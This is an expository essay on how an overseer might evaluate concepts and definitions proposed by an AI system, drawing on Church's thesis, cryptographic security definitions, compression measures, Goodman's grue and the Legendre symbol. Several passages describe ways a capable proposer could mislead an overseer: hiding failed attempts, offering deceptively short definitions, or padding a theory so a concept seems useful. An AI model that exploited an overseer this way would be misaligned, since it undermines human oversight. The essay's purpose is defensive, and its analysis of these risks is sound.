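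Even a successful squeeze can leave open why the valid arguments are valid. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes, in *Validity, the squeezing argument and alternative semantic systems*, examine a system of rules for Aristotle's syllogisms. On each of several theories of what the syllogisms mean, the arguments provable by the rules are exactly the valid ones. The theories are still not equivalent, because they use different structures to explain why those arguments are valid.

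Some logicians have tried to prove Church's thesis in a similar way. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith defends an informal proof and concedes that his is the minority view. In 2008, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of the thesis from four axioms about computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a proof will convince only those who already accept that the axioms describe computation correctly.

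### Three definitions of security with the same gap

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but decrypting it requires a private key. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave two definitions of security for such systems. A system has semantic security if seeing the encrypted form of a message barely helps an attacker efficiently work out anything about the message. A system has indistinguishability if an attacker who chooses two messages and receives the encrypted form of one, picked at random, can't tell which it is with a probability noticeably above 1/2.

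Semantic security concerns every fact about a message, while indistinguishability concerns only a guess about which of two messages was sent. Semantic security implies indistinguishability because which message was sent is itself a fact about the message. The converse is harder to prove. Roughly, if the encrypted form gave away some fact, an attacker could choose two messages that differ in that fact and tell them apart. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a simpler proof of the equivalence.

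Andrew Yao proposed a third definition. In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (1987), Micali, Rackoff and Sloan proved all three equivalent and took this as evidence that cryptographers had reached "the right formalization of the notion of security".

All three definitions assumed an attacker who can encrypt messages but never sees anything decrypted. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, a more powerful attacker can submit encrypted messages of their own and learn what they decrypt to. Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* lists the definitions that followed. In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung let the attacker have messages decrypted, but only before receiving the one they want to read. In 1991 Charles Rackoff, who had helped prove the original equivalence, and Daniel Simon also allowed decryption afterwards, for any message except that one. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork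 and Naor separately did the same that year. A system can satisfy the definitions of the 1980s and fail these later ones.

The earlier definitions were right about an attacker who only eavesdrops, but it was a mistake to treat their agreement as evidence about security in general. Watanabe, Shikata and Imai later proved that semantic security and indistinguishability are equivalent under any form of attack. The two definitions would have agreed whichever attacker cryptographers had assumed, so their agreement couldn't show that the assumption was right.

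A useful check on agreement between definitions is to list the assumptions they share, change one assumption at a time in every definition, and see whether the definitions still agree. If they do, the original agreement provides no evidence about whether that assumption is correct.

This check also applies to the definitions of computability. Suppose we let Turing machines look up the values of some function that no Turing machine can compute, and let recursive definitions use the same values. The two definitions still agree, but on a larger class of functions. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that we should forbid these lookups. The reason to forbid them comes from Turing's description of a person computing with pencil and paper, who has nowhere to look the values up.

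### How independent the attempts were

A small calculation shows how much the argument depends on independence. Suppose that each of two authors has a 1/2 chance of finding the right definition, and that an author who fails is equally likely to arrive at any of ten wrong ones. If they work independently, both are right with probability 1/4, and both make the same mistake with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/40. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

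(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/40) ≈ 0.91.

If the second author copies the first author's definition half the time, whether or not it is right, the chance that they are right when they agree falls to about 0.59. If the second author always copies it, the chance stays at 0.5, and we learn nothing from asking the second author.

The people who defined computability were only partly independent of each other. Church, Kleene and Rosser had studied Gödel's 1931 paper closely, used its methods and attended his 1934 lectures. But Church had built the λ-calculus as a foundation for mathematics, so he can't have designed it to match anyone's idea of computation. Turing reached his definition without knowing Church's. Emil Post independently described an imaginary worker who marks boxes in a row and erases the marks, which is essentially Turing's machine. Post also criticised Church for presenting his thesis as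 a definition, because this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

A definition can also assume the one it is supposed to confirm. Church gave another argument for his thesis, in which a function counts as computable if a system of logic can prove each of its values. He required every rule of the logic to be effectively calculable, and interpreted this to mean that every rule is recursive. It follows from that interpretation that the functions are recursive too. The historian of logic Wilfried Sieg called this interpretation the "stumbling block" in Church's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* is more sympathetic to Church, but it also reports Gandy's objection that mathematicians might one day discover a rule of proof whose steps aren't recursive. Turing avoided the problem in a similar argument by choosing one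 particular logic and describing a machine that would find everything provable in it.

### When one AI system writes every version

Suppose that an AI system proposes a concept and supports it with five definitions, along with proofs that they are equivalent. The proofs may be perfectly good. But an author who has one definition can produce others simply by rewording it, and this takes no new insight into the notion. Take the engineer's definition from earlier, on which a safe program never sends a message outside the company's network. Here are two more versions:

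- An accurate log of messages leaving the network never contains an entry from the program.
- Switching the program off would make no difference to the messages that outsiders receive from it.

One version describes what the program does, one describes a record and one describes what outsiders receive. They are equivalent, and the program that deletes the customer database is safe under all three.

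Using several systems helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. Systems trained on much the same text may leave out the same things even if different companies built them, just as AI judges can share errors. A proposer can also hide failed attempts here, as with held-out cases.

The agreement still has some value. If a slip in one version doesn't recur in the others, trying to prove them equivalent will expose it. Chen also describes using confluence to establish what he calls coding invariance, the assurance that a result doesn't depend on how someone represented the objects. Equivalent definitions can give that assurance even if one author wrote them all. Disagreement is informative no matter who wrote the definitions, because two definitions that classify a clear case differently can't both be correct.

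To make the attempts more independent, an overseer can look for definitions that people wrote before the AI system existed, preferably for another purpose, as Church did with the λ-calculus. The overseer can also give each new author only an informal description and a different set of known cases, and collect every definition before anyone tries to prove them equivalent. The authors can still all repeat a mistake in the description. If it mentions only leaks, every author may forget about deletion. So it also helps to ask one author to challenge the description, for example by looking for kinds of harm it leaves out.

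The overseer can also ask for an argument like Turing's, which derives the definition from plain claims about the notion and doesn't depend on independent authors. Turing's claims were about how a clerk works with pencil and paper, so a reader could judge them without following the mathematics. Many concepts won't have such familiar claims to start from.

The overseer can also measure independence to some extent by asking two systems to define notions that already have agreed definitions, including some that are easy to get wrong, such as "integer" in enlarged number systems. Suppose each system gets 10% of them wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same notion only about 1% of the time. If both are wrong about the same 8%, and in the same way, they share most of their errors and their agreement adds little evidence. The agreed definitions must be absent from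 the systems' training data, which is hard to arrange for well-known notions, or the test will measure what the systems remember.

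## Weighing how simple the concept is

When two definitions are equivalent, people can't use known cases to choose between them, and they usually prefer the simpler one. Simplicity matters more when two definitions agree on every known case but differ elsewhere, because the choice determines how the concept will apply to new cases.

A concept can be simple because its definition is short, because it relies on few primitive notions (terms left undefined), or because it makes the rest of the theory short. These can conflict. For example, logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" using only NAND, where "A NAND B" is true unless A and B are both true. That leaves one primitive notion instead of three, but "A or B" becomes

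(A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B).

Adding a notion that a theory doesn't strictly need can also make the theory shorter. For example, we can restate any claim about primes without the word "prime", but the claim gets longer.

The number of notions is easy to manipulate, because anyone can bundle several into one. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, make a similar point about theorems. Joining many theorems with "and" produces a single theorem, but it is about as long as the originals combined.

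### Adding the definition to the theory

To weigh a short definition against a short theory, we can add their lengths:

L(definition) + L(theory given the definition).

Here L is a length in symbols or bits. The concept simplifies the theory if this sum is less than the theory's length without it.

Suppose a theory keeps repeating an expression of 12 symbols, and we replace it with a single new symbol. The definition adds 14 symbols (the new symbol, an equals sign and the original 12). Each use saves 11 symbols, so n uses shorten the theory by 11n − 14 symbols overall. With one use the theory gets 3 symbols longer, with two it gets 8 shorter, and with ten it gets 96 shorter.

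Bengio and Whitammer write that a new symbol is already useful for compression if it appears more than once. By this count, that is true only for expressions of five symbols or more. Defining a symbol for a three-symbol expression takes 5 symbols and each use saves 2, so it must be used at least three times to save space overall.

Counting symbols ignores the fact that a larger vocabulary makes every symbol harder to specify. Picking one of 16 symbols takes 4 bits, while picking one of 17 takes about 4.09. If a theory of 1,000 symbols uses our expression twice, the definition shortens it to 992 symbols, but the total rises from 4,000 bits to about 4,055. The total falls below 4,000 only if the theory uses the expression at least four times. Giving rare symbols longer codes would reduce this effect. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*,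 describe a similar trade-off in the search for proofs. A new abstraction shortens proofs but gives the searcher more possible steps to consider at each point.

The sum ignores whether the definition is correct. One remedy is to include the known cases in the text and add a correction for each case the definition gets wrong. If each correction takes 5 symbols and a clause that repairs the definition takes 10, adding the clause makes the total shorter only if it fixes at least three cases. But this method counts all errors equally. With these lengths, we wouldn't repair a definition of "safe" that wrongly passes only one program, even if that program deletes the customer database.

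A proposer who also writes the theory can make almost any concept seem worth adding by using it often. The overseer should therefore choose the text before seeing the concept.

### Mathematics as compression

Some researchers think that compression distinguishes the mathematics people value from the endless other provable statements. Bengio and Whitammer suggested judging a set of theorems by how short it is and how many other provable statements follow from it in a few steps. They did not test the idea, and they concede that the full measure would take too much computation.

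*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) compares a mathematical model of compression with a real library. The model starts from the way we write numbers. With only a symbol for 1, writing 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols. Adding symbols for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 reduces this to 54, nine of each kind. Each symbol for a further power of ten multiplies the range by ten and adds only nine symbols to the longest expression.

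This works because the order of the symbols doesn't change their sum. If order matters, as it does in strings of letters, there are too many strings for a small stock of abbreviations to shorten them all. Aksenov and colleagues proved that if the number of abbreviations grows only polynomially with their length, they can't shorten every string by more than a constant factor.

They then examined a copy of Mathlib from October 2025, with about 464,000 definitions, theorems and other entries. For each entry they measured three things:

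- its wrapped length, the number of tokens in its source text
- its unwrapped length, the number of primitive terms after replacing every reference with what it stands for, all the way down
- its depth, the longest chain of references from the entry down to the primitives.

The median wrapped length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens from the shallowest entries to those about 300 levels deep. The median unwrapped length roughly doubled with each level, and the longest entry expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics compresses the way numbers do, rather than the way arbitrary strings do.

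That finding is about a whole library, so it gives little help in judging a single definition. Most of the compression seems to come from reusing theorems and lemmas. When Aksenov and colleagues counted only definition-like entries as abbreviations, they found little compression. Some entries also compress a lot for trivial reasons. The statement that zero is an infinitesimal takes 8 tokens and expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ primitive terms, because it applies an elaborate concept to the easiest case. Any large library whose contributors build short entries from earlier ones might show a similar pattern, whether or not its concepts were good.

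Aksenov and colleagues also proposed scores for individual entries, but they have not compared these scores with mathematicians' judgements. One score divides an entry's unwrapped length by its wrapped length. Another divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. Barkeshli and colleagues proposed a similar measure, which they call efficiency:

E(P) = m(P) / l(P),

where m(P) is the total length of the statements in the simplest proof of P, and l(P) is the length of P itself. They say that such measures "merely scratch the surface".

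A dull theorem can get an enormous score. One example is the statement that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. This statement can be short even for some gigantic values of k, because logicians can describe them very briefly. But if the system is consistent and rich enough, any proof of the statement inside it must be at least roughly √k symbols long. Aksenov and colleagues, who give this example, suggest also counting how much other high-scoring mathematics depends on an entry.

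### Length depends on the language

The main objection to measuring simplicity by length is that the result depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone observes it before a certain time t and finds it green, or observes it after t and finds it blue. For "bleen", the colours are the other way round. In our language the definitions are:

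grue = green if observed before t, otherwise blue

bleen = blue if observed before t, otherwise green.

Now imagine people who learned "grue" and "bleen" as basic words. They would define our colours like this:

green = grue if observed before t, otherwise bleen

blue = bleen if observed before t, otherwise grue.

These definitions are just as long as ours, and to these people "green" is the contrived word whose definition mentions a date. Every green emerald examined before t is also grue. If each group expects its simplest description to keep holding, we will expect green emeralds after t and they will expect blue ones.

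One reply is to measure length in a fixed standard language. An overseer could use Mathlib as it stood before the proposal, and count every definition added since as part of the new concept's length. A proposer then can't make a concept look short by first adding convenient vocabulary. But this makes an idea far from existing mathematics look complicated, however good it is. It also assumes that the existing vocabulary is good, which Goodman's example calls into question.

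Another reply relies on a result called the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program in language U that prints the text x. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every text x.

This is because we can write an interpreter for V in U, which is a U program that carries out instructions written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of any V program turns it into a U program, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. The same works in the other direction.

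A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a text of a billion bits, but it can matter a great deal for short definitions. If one definition takes 100 bits and another takes 130, a constant of 1,000 means the second could be shorter than the first in another language. The theorem puts no general limit on the constant c, and someone could design a language that makes it as large as they like. Also, no program can compute K for every text.

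The constant for translating between green and grue is small, since two short definitions are enough. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" differ in length by no more than that constant, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Observing more emeralds before t doesn't help, because both statements fit them all.

The theorem also doesn't apply to scores based on proof length. Aksenov and colleagues note that even when two formulations of a theory prove the same things, rewriting proofs from one in the other can lengthen them by more than any computable function of their original length.

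The philosopher David Lewis held that only some properties are natural. On his view, we should measure the length of a definition in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. Tappenden argues that the distinction applies to mathematics too. "Divisible by 2" seems natural, while "is π or a Riemann surface of genus 7" does not. If there are natural properties, green may really be simpler than grue. But Tappenden describes Lewis as noncommittal about what makes a property natural, so Lewis's view gives an overseer no procedure for finding natural properties. Identifying them by their short definitions would be circular, because we need to know which properties are natural before we can measure length. The evidence that a property is natural has to come from elsewhere, such as what the concept explains.

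### Shortness as a sign of naturalness

In January 2006, subscribers to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list discussed whether shortness could distinguish natural statements from contrived ones. The logician Harvey Friedman had examples of statements that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute, and he wanted to show that mathematicians would regard them as natural.

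Friedman (2006), in *Naturalness*, considered measuring a statement's length in the primitive notation of set theory, but called this "probably worthless" because almost everything becomes long in that notation. He preferred to measure length in the ordinary vocabulary of a field and compare it with the length of the field's main theorems. To find that vocabulary, one could count how often concepts appear in journals and textbooks, or ask which ones a conference speaker can use without defining them. In graph theory, these would include "vertex", "edge" and "path".

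In *Naturalness*, Weiermann (2006) extended the idea to definitions, using the example of well-orderings, which are orderings where every non-empty collection has a first member. Over a wide range, the known natural ones have short definitions. One can rig a well-ordering by building the statement that arithmetic is consistent into its definition, but that definition is long when written out in full. This supports counting everything needed to define a new symbol, not just the symbol itself, when judging how simple a proposed concept is.

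Chow (2006), in *Naturalness*, doubted that a statement's length could measure how natural it is, even in the right vocabulary. A short statement can still be strange and unrelated to anything else. He suggested drawing a network of known theorems and conjectures, linking related ones, and calling a statement natural if it has many links and lies near the centre. He admitted that "related" was the vaguest part. His proposal also makes it hard to recognise a good concept early, since a new one has few links.

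### How people use simplicity

Inglis and Aberdein (2014) found in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* that mathematicians' ratings of the beauty and simplicity of proofs were "almost entirely unrelated", although mathematicians often say that beautiful mathematics is simple. Using a method from personality research, they had mathematicians rate how well many adjectives described proofs. They then applied factor analysis, which finds groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. The ratings varied along four dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

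An earlier survey by David Wells had more mixed results. He asked 68 mathematicians to rate the beauty of 24 theorems, and Euler's formula for polyhedra was among the three favourites. Some participants marked theorems down for lacking a simple proof, but others did so for seeming too easy.

Mathematicians also disagree about the same piece of work. For *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate one published proof using 20 adjectives, and the ratings varied widely on all four dimensions. These studies are about proofs, and people may judge definitions differently. Still, an overseer who hears an expert call a concept elegant shouldn't assume the expert means it is simple, or that other experts would agree.

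Outside mathematics, people tend to treat simplicity as a sign of truth. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments in which the simpler explanation was the one with fewer causes. In one scenario, participants acted as doctors to aliens and had to choose between one disease that explained both of a patient's symptoms and two diseases that explained one each. When nothing else separated the explanations, they preferred the simpler one. When simplicity and probability conflicted, they generally chose two diseases only if that explanation was about four times as probable. Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity to estimate how probable an explanation is when they lack clear information.

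People don't always prefer simple explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment in which 544 adults showed the strongest preference for a simple explanation when choosing between one cause and two causes for two independent effects. The preference was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that together were enough to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement of causes.

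An overseer without expertise is in much the same position as Lombrozo's participants when they lacked clear information about probability. A capable proposer could exploit this by offering a short definition when the correct one is longer.

### When a short definition is good evidence

Shortness does provide some protection against a definition that someone has fitted to the known cases. There are relatively few short definitions, so it is less likely that a wrong one fits by luck. A language with 32 symbols has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ strings of up to 12 symbols. A definition that errs in at least 5% of cases fits m randomly drawn cases with probability at most 0.95ᵐ. The chance that any wrong definition of this length fits them all is therefore at most

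1.2 × 10¹⁸ × 0.95ᵐ,

which falls below 0.05 at about 870 cases. For definitions of up to 24 symbols, it takes about 1,680 cases.

This is many more than the 60 cases that were enough to test one definition on fresh cases. But the calculation allows for a proposer who has seen all 870 cases and searched through every short definition for one that fits. So an overseer who can't keep any cases secret can still learn something from a good fit, if the definition is short in a language fixed beforehand.

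A short definition is much weaker evidence that a concept is fruitful, because a definition's form barely predicts how much people will later use the concept.

Like any test on known cases, the calculation also works only if those cases resemble the ones that will matter later. If a leak is the only possible harm in every known case, adding "and destroys no data" to the engineer's definition of a safe program makes it longer without improving its fit. An overseer who preferred the shorter definition would then remove the clause that rules out destroying the database.

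## Telling real unification from relabelling

A concept that connects facts that had seemed separate may help to explain them, and people often treat this as a strong reason to accept it. But a gerrymandered definition, which joins unrelated cases under one name, can appear to do the same. The length of a definition doesn't show whether the things it covers belong together.

### Counting facts and counting arguments

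Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. His example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. We can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, from those laws. If the theory did only this, it would have swapped one unexplained fact for another. But the same laws also explain Graham's law, about how gases diffuse, and the amount of heat needed to warm a gas. The laws of mechanics therefore replace three unexplained facts, and they also account for the orbits of planets and the fall of stones.

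Telling unification from relabelling requires a way to count facts. Joining the Boyle–Charles law and Graham's law with "and" gives a single sentence that explains neither. Friedman therefore counted a sentence as one law only if it doesn't divide into parts that people could accept on separate grounds. The evidence for the Boyle–Charles law doesn't establish Graham's law, so the joint sentence counts as two. He couldn't rely on logic alone, because logic lets any law S be divided into "P" and "if P, then S", where P is any consequence of S. But the only reason to believe "if P, then S" may be S itself. Friedman admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to say about when grounds are separate.

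In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Philip Kitcher proposed that explaining is unifying, a view he developed further in 1989. He measured unification by counting patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and rules for filling them. In Mendel's genetics, for example, a parent passes on each of its two copies of a gene with probability 1/2, and we can use this to calculate how common a trait should be among the offspring. The same steps work for the colour of peas and for some inherited diseases.

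On Kitcher's measure, a set of patterns unifies our beliefs better if

- it yields more conclusions
- it uses fewer patterns
- the patterns are stricter, meaning that they put tighter limits on what can fill the blanks.

The last condition excludes a "pattern" so loose that every argument fits it. The measure doesn't specify how to weigh the three conditions against each other. Two patterns are better than five equally strict ones that yield the same 100 conclusions, but if the five also yield 20 more, the measure doesn't determine which set is better.

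Patterns are as hard to count as facts. Suppose a magician waves his hands over some salt, the salt dissolves in water, and someone explains that it was "hexed" and that all hexed salt dissolves. The chemical explanation is better because its pattern also covers unhexed salt. Anyone who keeps both patterns has one more than necessary. But a defender of hexing could merge them, using the property "is hexed, or is unhexed and made of sodium chloride", and claim to have only one.

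Kitcher's answer was to allow only projectable properties, those for which the cases we have examined support conclusions about the cases we haven't. Finding that several milkshakes are sweet gives us no reason to think Saturn is sweet, so "is a milkshake or Saturn" is not projectable. The test is useful, but applying it takes knowledge of the subject. "Is light or an electromagnetic disturbance" would have looked just as contrived before James Clerk Maxwell showed that both are waves of the same kind travelling at the same speed.

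Blanco, Ginnobili and Lorenzano (2019), in *La capacidad unificadora de las teorías científicas*, argue that the demand for strict patterns fits badly with real unifying theories, whose applications are typically very varied. If they are right, someone who insists on strict patterns may reject a good concept because it applies to very different things.

### The Legendre symbol

Tappenden examines a case from number theory where it is hard to tell at first whether a definition unifies anything. Two whole numbers are equal modulo 7 if they leave the same remainder on division by 7, and a number is a square modulo 7 if it equals the square of a whole number modulo 7. The squares of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so the non-zero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4.

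The law of quadratic reciprocity relates two questions about different odd primes p and q: whether p is a square modulo q, and whether q is a square modulo p. The answers are opposite if both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and the same otherwise.

For 3 and 5, the answers should agree, because 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The non-zero squares modulo 5 are 1 and 4, so 3 is not a square modulo 5. The only non-zero square modulo 3 is 1, and 5 equals 2 modulo 3, so 5 is not a square modulo 3. For 3 and 7, which both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, the answers should differ. They do, because 3 is not a square modulo 7, but 7 equals 1 modulo 3, which is a square.

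The Legendre symbol gives a way to state the law without separate cases. Mathematicians write it (n/p), although it isn't a fraction, and define it for any odd prime p:

- (n/p) = 1 if n is a non-zero square modulo p
- (n/p) = −1 if n is not a square modulo p
- (n/p) = 0 if p divides n.

The law then becomes

(p/q) (q/p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4).

The exponent is odd only when both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. The two examples come out as before:

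| p and q | (p/q) | (q/p) | Product | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 7 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced the Legendre symbol and the word "reciprocity". According to *Legendre-Teege Quadratic Reciprocity* (2022), Franz Lemmermeyer lists 314 published proofs of quadratic reciprocity up to 2015, more than for any theorem except Pythagoras's. Mathematicians kept looking for new proofs partly because the early ones established the law without explaining why remainders on division by p are related to remainders on division by q, when the two seem to have nothing to do with each other.

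### From eight cases to two

Gauss's first proof of quadratic reciprocity used only mathematical induction. It assumes the law for all pairs of primes below a prime q, then proves it for q and any smaller prime p. The argument depends on whether q leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4, whether p leaves remainder 1 or 3, and whether p is a square modulo q. This gives eight cases, and Gauss proved each one separately. Legendre had also divided the law into eight cases, as *Harbingers of Artin’s Reciprocity Law* (2011) describes.

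In the 1850s Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet reduced Gauss's eight cases to two. His first case is that p or −p is a square modulo q, and his second is that neither is. If q leaves remainder 3, exactly one of p and −p is a square modulo q, so all four of Gauss's cases with such a q belong to the first case. If q leaves remainder 1, p and −p are either both squares or both non-squares, so two of Gauss's other four cases belong to the first case and two to the second.

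Take p = 19 and q = 31 as an example of the first case. Since 22² = 484 = 15 × 31 + 19, the number 19 is a square modulo 31, and

15 × 31 = 22² − 19.

This makes 15 × 31 a square modulo 19, so (15/19) and (31/19) are equal. We can therefore find (31/19) from (15/19), and the prime factors of 15, which are 3 and 5, are both below 31. The equation also makes 19 a square modulo 3 and modulo 5.

This is where the symbol helps. Dirichlet used a slight generalisation that allows the lower number to be composite, by multiplying the symbols for its prime factors:

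(19/15) = (19/3) (19/5) = 1 × 1 = 1.

The law for smaller primes extends to this generalised symbol. Because 15 and 19 both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, (15/19) is the opposite of (19/15), which makes (15/19) equal to −1. So (31/19) = −1, while (19/31) = 1, as the law requires.

In other examples the number in place of 15 can have many prime factors, some leaving remainder 1 and some remainder 3. The generalised symbol lets us handle the number in one calculation instead of keeping track of the two kinds of factor separately. In Dirichlet's second case, we find another prime r that is also not a square modulo q. The product pr is then a square modulo q, which leads to a similar equation.

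### The objection

The symbol gives a shorter law and a proof with fewer cases, but Tappenden points out that it looks like an obvious gerrymander. Its definition has three clauses, so the cases may just have moved from the theorem into the definition. We could "unify" the theories of milkshakes and Saturn in the same way, and philosophers are often suspicious of any property whose definition joins alternatives with "or". On this view, the symbol is a notational trick that helps only because people find many cases tiring.

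The short statement is weak evidence, because the law can also be stated briefly without the symbol. Let q* be q if q leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and −q if it leaves remainder 3. The law is then that p is a square modulo q exactly when q* is a square modulo p. This time the cases are in the definition of q*.

A deliberately bad concept shows how easily such a trick can produce a law. Corfield (2005), in *Mathematical Kinds, or Being Kind to Mathematics*, starts from the fact that 13 and its reversal, 31, are both prime. Writing thirteen in other bases and reversing its digits also gives a prime in almost every case. The exceptions are 8, in base 6, and 1, in base 13. Both are perfect cubes, so he defines a number as "cubeprime" if it is a prime or a perfect cube. He then has the law that the reversal of thirteen is cubeprime in any base. The law also holds for 2, 3, 5 and 7, but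 it fails for 11, which is 23 in base 4 and whose reversal, 32, is 14 in base 10. To save the law, he has to introduce "cubeprimeproduct", which also covers products of two primes.

Corfield contrasts this with another fact about 13, that it equals 2² + 3². An odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when dividing it by 4 leaves remainder 1. Gauss's extended number system, which includes i, the square root of −1, helps to explain this, because in that system 13 factors as (2 + 3i)(2 − 3i) and so is no longer prime.

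### Why mathematicians count the symbol as natural

Tappenden replies that we can't tell from a definition's wording whether it groups cases arbitrarily. Mathematicians study the Legendre symbol itself, and they can investigate whether it marks a real distinction.

One of their findings is that the symbol is multiplicative:

(mn/p) = (m/p) (n/p).

For numbers that p doesn't divide, Conrad (2024) breaks this into three facts. The product of two squares is a square, the product of a square and a non-square is a non-square, and, surprisingly, the product of two non-squares is a square. For example, 3 and 5 are non-squares modulo 7, but their product is 15, which equals 1 modulo 7 and is therefore a square.

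The definition alone doesn't guarantee that the product of two non-squares is a square. Modulo 8, every odd number that doesn't leave remainder 1 is a non-square. The rule fails there because 3 and 5 are non-squares, and their product, 15, leaves remainder 7, which is also a non-square. The rule holds modulo an odd prime because exactly half of the non-zero remainders are squares. Multiplying the non-zero remainders by a non-square rearranges them, and the squares become all the non-squares, so the non-squares must become the squares.

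Multiplicativity also makes the symbol useful for calculation. Berger (2024), in *Three proofs of quadratic reciprocity and their impact on twentieth century mathematics*, uses it to test whether 14 is a square modulo 41. We have (14/41) = (2/41)(7/41), and (2/41) is 1 because 17² = 7 × 41 + 2. By reciprocity, (7/41) = (41/7), which is −1 because 41 equals 6 modulo 7 and 6 is not a square modulo 7. The product is therefore −1, so 14 is not a square modulo 41.

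Multiplicativity almost determines the Legendre symbol. A homomorphism is a function that respects an operation, here multiplication. There are 64 ways to assign 1 or −1 to the six non-zero remainders modulo 7, but only two of them are homomorphisms. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every non-zero remainder, so the value at 3 fixes all the others. If 3 gets 1, every remainder gets 1. If 3 gets −1, the signs alternate along the list, which gives the Legendre symbol, with 2, 4 and 1 getting 1 and the rest getting −1.

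The same is true for every odd prime. As AoPS Wiki's *Quadratic reciprocity* notes, we can define the symbol as the only non-trivial homomorphism on the non-zero remainders, with the value 0 added for multiples of p. This definition doesn't mention squares or have separate clauses for 1 and −1, so those clauses came from one way of introducing the function.

The concept behind the symbol also supported correct predictions. Euler conjectured the law from examples decades before Gauss proved it. Tappenden had earlier doubted whether projectability makes sense in mathematics, but he takes Euler's success as evidence that "is a square modulo p" has as good a claim to being projectable as "green" does.

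The symbol's place in a wider theory is stronger evidence. Gauss wanted a similar law for fourth powers, and found that he had to extend the whole numbers to numbers of the form a + bi. There the matching symbol takes four values, 1, i, −1 and −i, instead of two. In 1900 David Hilbert included the search for the most general reciprocity law in his list of central problems, and Emil Artin later found a law that covers many of these cases at once, using a function now called the Artin symbol. Quadratic reciprocity comes from applying this function to the number system made by adding √q* to the rational numbers. That system has two symmetries, one that leaves everything fixed and one that exchanges √q* and −√q*. For each prime p other than 2 and q, the Artin symbol is the first symmetry if q* is a square modulo p and the second if it isn't. Writing 1 for the first and −1 for the second gives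 the Legendre symbol. The quantity q*, which looked like another trick, is therefore part of the same theory.

Tappenden adds that anyone can generalize a theorem, and that most generalizations are uninteresting. This one matters because it links areas such as the division of the circle and complex analysis, and because mathematicians from different fields regard it as the explanation of the original law.

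### Testing a new concept

The case suggests three questions to ask about a concept that claims to unify something.

**Does it have properties that nobody built in?** Properties that follow immediately from the definition don't count as evidence. For the Legendre symbol, one of these is that n and n + p always get the same value. Multiplicativity is better evidence because it needs an argument. But even a contrived concept has some consequences that take work to prove, so it helps to change one part of the definition, as in the modulo 8 example, and see whether the property disappears. A property that survives almost any change is weak evidence for the concept.

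**Does it survive in a wider domain?** The two definitions of "prime" mentioned earlier, one about a number's divisors and one about the products it divides, agree for whole numbers above 1 but not for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Among these numbers, 2 has no proper factors, so it meets the first definition. It fails the second because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but divides neither factor. Tappenden reports that number theorists kept the definition about products because the most important facts about primes depend on it.

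A concept extended to a wider domain may keep some of its properties and lose others. With Dirichlet's generalised symbol, (2/15) = (2/3)(2/5) = (−1)(−1) = 1, although 2 is not a square modulo 15. A value of 1 no longer guarantees that a number is a square, but the symbol is still multiplicative and still obeys the reciprocity law. A proposer can also choose a wider domain in which the concept is bound to work, so the tester should choose one that people were already interested in.

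**Does one argument now replace several?** If the proof splits into cases as soon as it uses the definition, and the branches have nothing in common, the concept has only hidden the cases. By contrast, Dirichlet's first case handles six of Gauss's eight cases with one equation and one calculation. Counting cases without reading the proof isn't enough, since anyone can join eight arguments with "or" and call the result one argument.

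Suppose a software company calls a program "sound" if it sends no message outside the company's network or is on a list of forty approved programs, and someone proves that every sound program has passed an audit. The proof has two separate parts, an argument about programs that send nothing outside and a check of the list. Combining sound programs doesn't always give a sound one. Two programs that send nothing outside still send nothing outside when run one after the other, but two approved programs that do send messages outside form a combination that isn't on the list. The list also doesn't apply at another company. The theorem is true, but "sound" is a gerrymandered concept on all three counts.

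### Does naturalness depend on people?

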